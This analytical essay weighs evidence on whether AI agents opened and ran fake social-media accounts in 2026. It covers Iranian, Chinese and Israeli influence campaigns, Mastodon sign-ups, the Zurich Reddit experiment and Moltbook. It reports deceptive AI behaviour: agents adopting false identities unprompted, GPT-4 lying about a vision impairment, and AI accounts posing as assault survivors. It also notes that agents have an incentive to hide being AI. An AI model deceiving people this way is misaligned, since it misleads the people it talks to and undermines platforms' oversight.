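Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that people in Iran used to target Americans. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. According to both the report and The New York Times, the accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians.

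The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also says that Axios reported on the Iranian campaign earlier. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* covers the 35 accounts in Meta's report. The two descriptions are therefore almost certainly of the same operation, although it may have had more accounts on X and TikTok, which Meta doesn't control.

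Meta describes a much larger role for people. It says the network's operators used fake personas to manage meme accounts and approach real users, and produced content, "some of which was AI-generated". It doesn't mention agents when describing the network. Axios adds that the tactics weren't especially novel. Elsewhere in its report, Meta says it hasn't yet seen hostile groups use agentic models "extensively at scale".

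Both descriptions could be accurate. Meta refers to "operators" in most of its cases, including highly automated ones, so the word doesn't show that people typed the posts. Meta sees only the activity that reaches its platforms, not the machines on which an open-weight model runs, and US intelligence agencies may have learned about the agents another way. Or the officials may have used "agent" to mean simpler automation, or the newspaper's general description may fit some of the four campaigns better than others.

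The numbers are inconclusive. Hundreds of agents would be far too many for 35 accounts, but "hundreds" seems to be the total for all the campaigns. Iran's Instagram accounts outnumbered its Facebook accounts by almost eight to one. Automated sign-up could explain this, since it worked on Instagram but not on Facebook in the StratCom experiment, but people who wanted to post memes could also have preferred Instagram.

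The newspaper's sources say that the Iranian state backed the campaign, so the state presumably paid for it. Meta says only that it found links to people in Iran. The accounts were active during the first half of 2026, so each could have lasted up to six months, but this doesn't show that any did. Meta found them through an internal investigation.

If 79,400 people followed the 31 accounts, each account had at least 2,560 followers on average, and more if some people followed several. The operators also messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose working together, but nobody accepted, according to a Meta spokesperson quoted by Axios. The spokesperson called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

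The Jerusalem Post's shortened quotation from another passage in Meta's report makes the campaigns sound more independent than Meta claimed. The newspaper quotes Meta as saying that automated systems can now produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but omits the next words, "per unit of output". Someone who supervises a program that writes 10,000 comments a day hardly intervenes in any single comment, but the program may still stop within a week if that person leaves.

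### China's experiments

Much less is known about the Chinese campaign. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), officials said the campaign had experimented with the same approach as Iran's. The article doesn't give the number of accounts or followers, or how long the accounts lasted.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese operations still relied mainly on people in 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a case where people ran the accounts and prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for posts in which they posed as Americans of various backgrounds. OpenAI thinks these operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They also uploaded a report on their strategy, which covered setting up accounts designed to evade detection.

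OpenAI could establish this because it had the prompts and the file that the operators submitted through its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no model company would have had those records. Campaigns built on open-weight models are therefore harder to confirm and to stop, and we can't easily tell how common they are.

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies, suggests that agent-run accounts were not yet common on X. It used machine learning to find covert accounts that promoted Russian or Chinese views in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, without a major increase, and their posting fell by half over the period. The company concluded that the operators weren't widely using agents to create accounts. They reused old accounts for new campaigns instead,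 either because they lacked the skills to use agents this way or because X's defences were good enough to prevent it.

This study covered only accounts that persisted over time and left out "burner" accounts created to spread a single story, so an agent that opened hundreds of accounts and lost them within days would hardly appear in it. The study also didn't cover Iran. Its method had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts it identified were false positives.

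Still, reusing old accounts makes sense because an account's history is hard to replace. Two Six Technologies also found that the accounts had become slower and more humanlike, with more of the pro-Russian ones going quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. These changes make accounts harder to detect, but the typical account still got only one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts.

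### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

IntelEye is the only operator in the newspaper's report to have discussed its campaign publicly. Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the company in Tel Aviv in 2023. It bought about 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, rather than having the agents open their own. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and commented on posts and videos about Israel's coming election, some in support of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him.

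IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company was researching how people could misuse poorly protected models and that it doesn't run influence campaigns. According to ynet, he said that the model had chosen the topics and written the texts without direct human involvement. He conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. His statements are more useful than those of unnamed officials because he knows how the system worked, but he had an interest in making the project sound like research.

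Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts ever worked. The Jerusalem Post reports that the rest weren't operational but doesn't explain why. Platforms may have suspended them before the agents could use them, the sellers may have delivered accounts that didn't work, or IntelEye may never have activated them. If all 9,000 failed, the failure rate was about 90%, higher than in the StratCom experiment, where 82% of purchased bots disappeared from X within five weeks.

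Even so, the accounts may have cost very little. At the average prices in that experiment, 10,000 accounts would cost about €80 on Instagram, €130 on X or €860 on Facebook. With one account in ten working, each working account would cost about 8 to 86 cents. A buyer at these prices can afford to discard most of the accounts, though IntelEye may have paid more, particularly if it bought older ones.

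The campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. Sellek said the agents were supposed to boost engagement with their comments but weren't very successful. US intelligence and social media companies had noticed the activity by early 2026. A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper its automated systems had removed most of the accounts, whereas it took an investigation to find the much smaller Iranian network. That would make sense if a thousand similar accounts are easier to detect than a few dozen. Neither company says how long the accounts lasted.

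Sellers can easily meet an order of this size. Meta reports finding about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, most of them dormant. It believes the producers were storing them for buyers to use later as aged accounts. At StratCom's average price for a new Facebook account, they would be worth about €49,000, and their age should have made them worth more. Dormant accounts are hard to detect from content because they don't post any.

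The second Israeli campaign is harder to classify. The Times of Israel says that the newspaper identified it as a "commercial operation based in Israel" described in Meta's August report. Meta doesn't name the operation's owner. It removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts from what appears to be the same network. Meta thinks the operators worked for several paying clients and that their targets included France's municipal elections and politics in Togo and Gabon.

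The operators set up main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious groups and activists. People ran these accounts, which had about 248,000 followers on Instagram. Clusters of automated accounts made them look popular by posting relevant comments written by an AI service. The automated accounts may not have been agents, since a simple script can send each post to a model and publish the reply.

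### Small servers and Reddit

Much smaller cases show sign-up more clearly. In *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, Andy, an agent that runs on Claude under an operator's direction, describes registering on about a dozen Mastodon servers over several weeks. Andy disclosed that the accounts were run by an AI. The largest server, mastodon.social, suspended Andy's account on the grounds that the server doesn't host generative AI accounts. The posts cited in the decision included one in which Andy explained that it keeps memory files and has an operator.

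Andy had already registered on other servers before the suspension. It claims accounts on seven, but its own list shows that only the one on toot.wales works. Three were stuck because the email confirmation page included a CAPTCHA that Andy couldn't solve, though it noted that a human or a paid solving service could. Andy couldn't log in to the other three. One working account from a dozen attempts is a poor result, given that many servers on the network welcome bots.

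This is an agent's own story, and nobody seems to have checked it. It omits how much the operator helped with the registrations, who paid for the model, and where the email address came from. But its admissions of failure make it more believable than an advertisement. The CAPTCHA failures also fit the finding that agents using the wrong software can't pass a puzzle however good their model is.

Language models pass sign-up checks more easily when the check is a written answer. Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as aphyr, helps run a Mastodon server for about 600 members of the queer leather community. Applicants have to write a sentence or two about themselves. In almost six years, this requirement had let in only a handful of spammers. In 2025, an applicant called "mrfr" submitted a well-written answer that mentioned suitable interests. Kingsbury thought the style slightly machine-like but approved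 the application, and within hours the account was advertising a report on graphene batteries.

Administrators of other servers had received applications from the same username, each adapted to the server's theme, and at least one had rejected the application. Kingsbury strongly suspects that a program used a language model to assess each server and write a fitting application. A person with a chatbot could have done the same, but so much effort would hardly be worthwhile for a server with a few hundred members. The reused username exposed the campaign, much as posts containing the model's refusals exposed the fox8 botnet. All the accounts also linked to the same company's website.

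These mistakes would be easy to correct, and Kingsbury sees no reliable way to reject such applications without also rejecting real people. Charging for membership might work better. In a comment on the post, Tim Bray says that another server, CoSocial.ca, charges $50 a year. That is about 500 times the average price of a phone code for X, so a spammer who expects to lose each account within hours couldn't afford it. An agent that needed only one lasting account could afford it if it had $50 and a way to pay.

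Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on Reddit users who didn't know they were part of an experiment. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Some accounts claimed personal experiences, such as having survived sexual assault. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it, and many users were furious.

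Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts by the time the researchers revealed them. The other 13 were still active and might have gone undetected for much longer. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents, because the researchers supplied the accounts and said they had reviewed every comment before it appeared. The model wrote persuasive comments but didn't have to keep an account running.

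Andy lost its account on mastodon.social partly because it had been open about being an AI. A covert agent might have kept the account, which gives agents a practical reason to hide what they are. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had used false identities without anyone asking them to. GPT-4's false claim of a vision impairment in 2023 was an early example of this. A willingness to lie doesn't help an agent receive a text message, but it can make an account covert even if the operator never intended that.

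### Moltbook and the problem of telling who is acting

People aren't supposed to post on Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents, but its posts don't reliably show what agents do without people. It opened on 28 January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million agents, some of which appeared to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity. The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database unprotected. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated all the agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone with an agent's access key could also post under its name.

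In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used OpenClaw's heartbeat timer to try to work out how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting by themselves. An agent that posts only when the timer triggers it should post at regular intervals. The intervals should vary more if its owner keeps telling it to post.

Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It is zero if all the gaps are equal. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% fell into the first group and 36.8% into the second. The remaining 36.7% were ambiguous.

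The method probably misses some agents that were acting on their own, because an OpenClaw agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes up. If it posts on a fraction p of its wake-ups, chosen at random, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its wake-ups would score about 0.71 and land in the ambiguous group, even with no human involvement. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The threshold of 1 is safer, because random skipping alone never raises the expected value that high.

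Small samples add more uncertainty. An agent with three posts has only two gaps to compare, so a couple of skipped wake-ups can move it from the most regular category to the ambiguous one. An account can also look autonomous when a person writes its posts and schedules them at equal intervals. And if the agent does write everything itself, its rhythm is still not evidence of who opened the account or pays for the model.

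Li checked the method against other signs of human involvement. For example, the share of agents whose owners had Twitter accounts with no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular posters to 28.5% among the least regular. Throwaway accounts like these may belong to people trying to manipulate the forum. The pattern is very unlikely to be chance in such a large sample, but it is weak, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

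The security breach accidentally provided a better test by forcing Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. When the site came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's access key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that owners who had been prompting their agents noticed the outage and reconnected them quickly, while agents left to themselves had to wait for their owners to notice. Some of the difference may arise because very active agents tend to post in bursts.

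The reset matters more than the percentages for judging whether agents can keep accounts running unaided. When it invalidated their keys, agents of both kinds stopped until a human stepped in, including any that had posted for days without help. A challenge from a large platform could also stop an agent until a human helps.

Nobody has published a comparable test for the Iranian campaign. Meta's removal of the 35 accounts could have been one if someone had recorded whether the agents opened new accounts without their operators' help. Meta doesn't report whether the network tried to return.

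Moltbook also shows that impressive behaviour is poor evidence of an agent's independence. Li traced six of the forum's most famous episodes to the agents that started them. Three of those agents posted at irregular intervals, one had an ambiguous pattern and two hadn't posted enough to classify, so none of the episodes clearly began with an agent acting by itself. A high volume of comments is also poor evidence, since four accounts wrote 32% of all comments (about 130,000), apparently as part of one coordinated operation.

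### Who did each task

The table sorts the tasks of running an account by who did them. It includes CHATTERBOX, OpenLife and the agent Ash from earlier sections because they document tasks that the newer reports leave out. Where the only evidence is a claim, the table lists who made it.

| Task | Done by the agent | Bought in | Supplied by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Iranian and Chinese campaigns, according to US officials; Andy, by its own account | IntelEye (10,000 accounts) | Zurich experiment; OpenLife |
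| Getting an email address | No confirmed case | No confirmed case | CHATTERBOX; Ash |
| Getting phone codes | No confirmed case | CHATTERBOX, through a service the researchers chose | CHATTERBOX's SIM cards for WhatsApp |
| Passing CAPTCHAs at sign-up | No confirmed case; Andy failed on three servers | No confirmed case | No confirmed case |
| Choosing topics | IntelEye, according to its co-founder; some Moltbook agents | – | Iranian campaign, at least in part, judging by Meta's report |
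| Writing posts and comments | IntelEye; Andy; some Moltbook agents; Zurich experiment | – | Iranian campaign, in part; Zurich researchers reviewed every comment |
| Restoring access after a failure | No confirmed case | No confirmed case | Moltbook after the reset; OpenLife |
| Replacing suspended accounts | No confirmed case | No confirmed case | No confirmed case |
| Building the system and setting its goals | No confirmed case | – | Iranian and Chinese campaigns; IntelEye; Zurich experiment |
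| Paying for the model and computing | No confirmed case | – | IntelEye; Zurich experiment; OpenLife; presumably the Iranian and Chinese campaigns |
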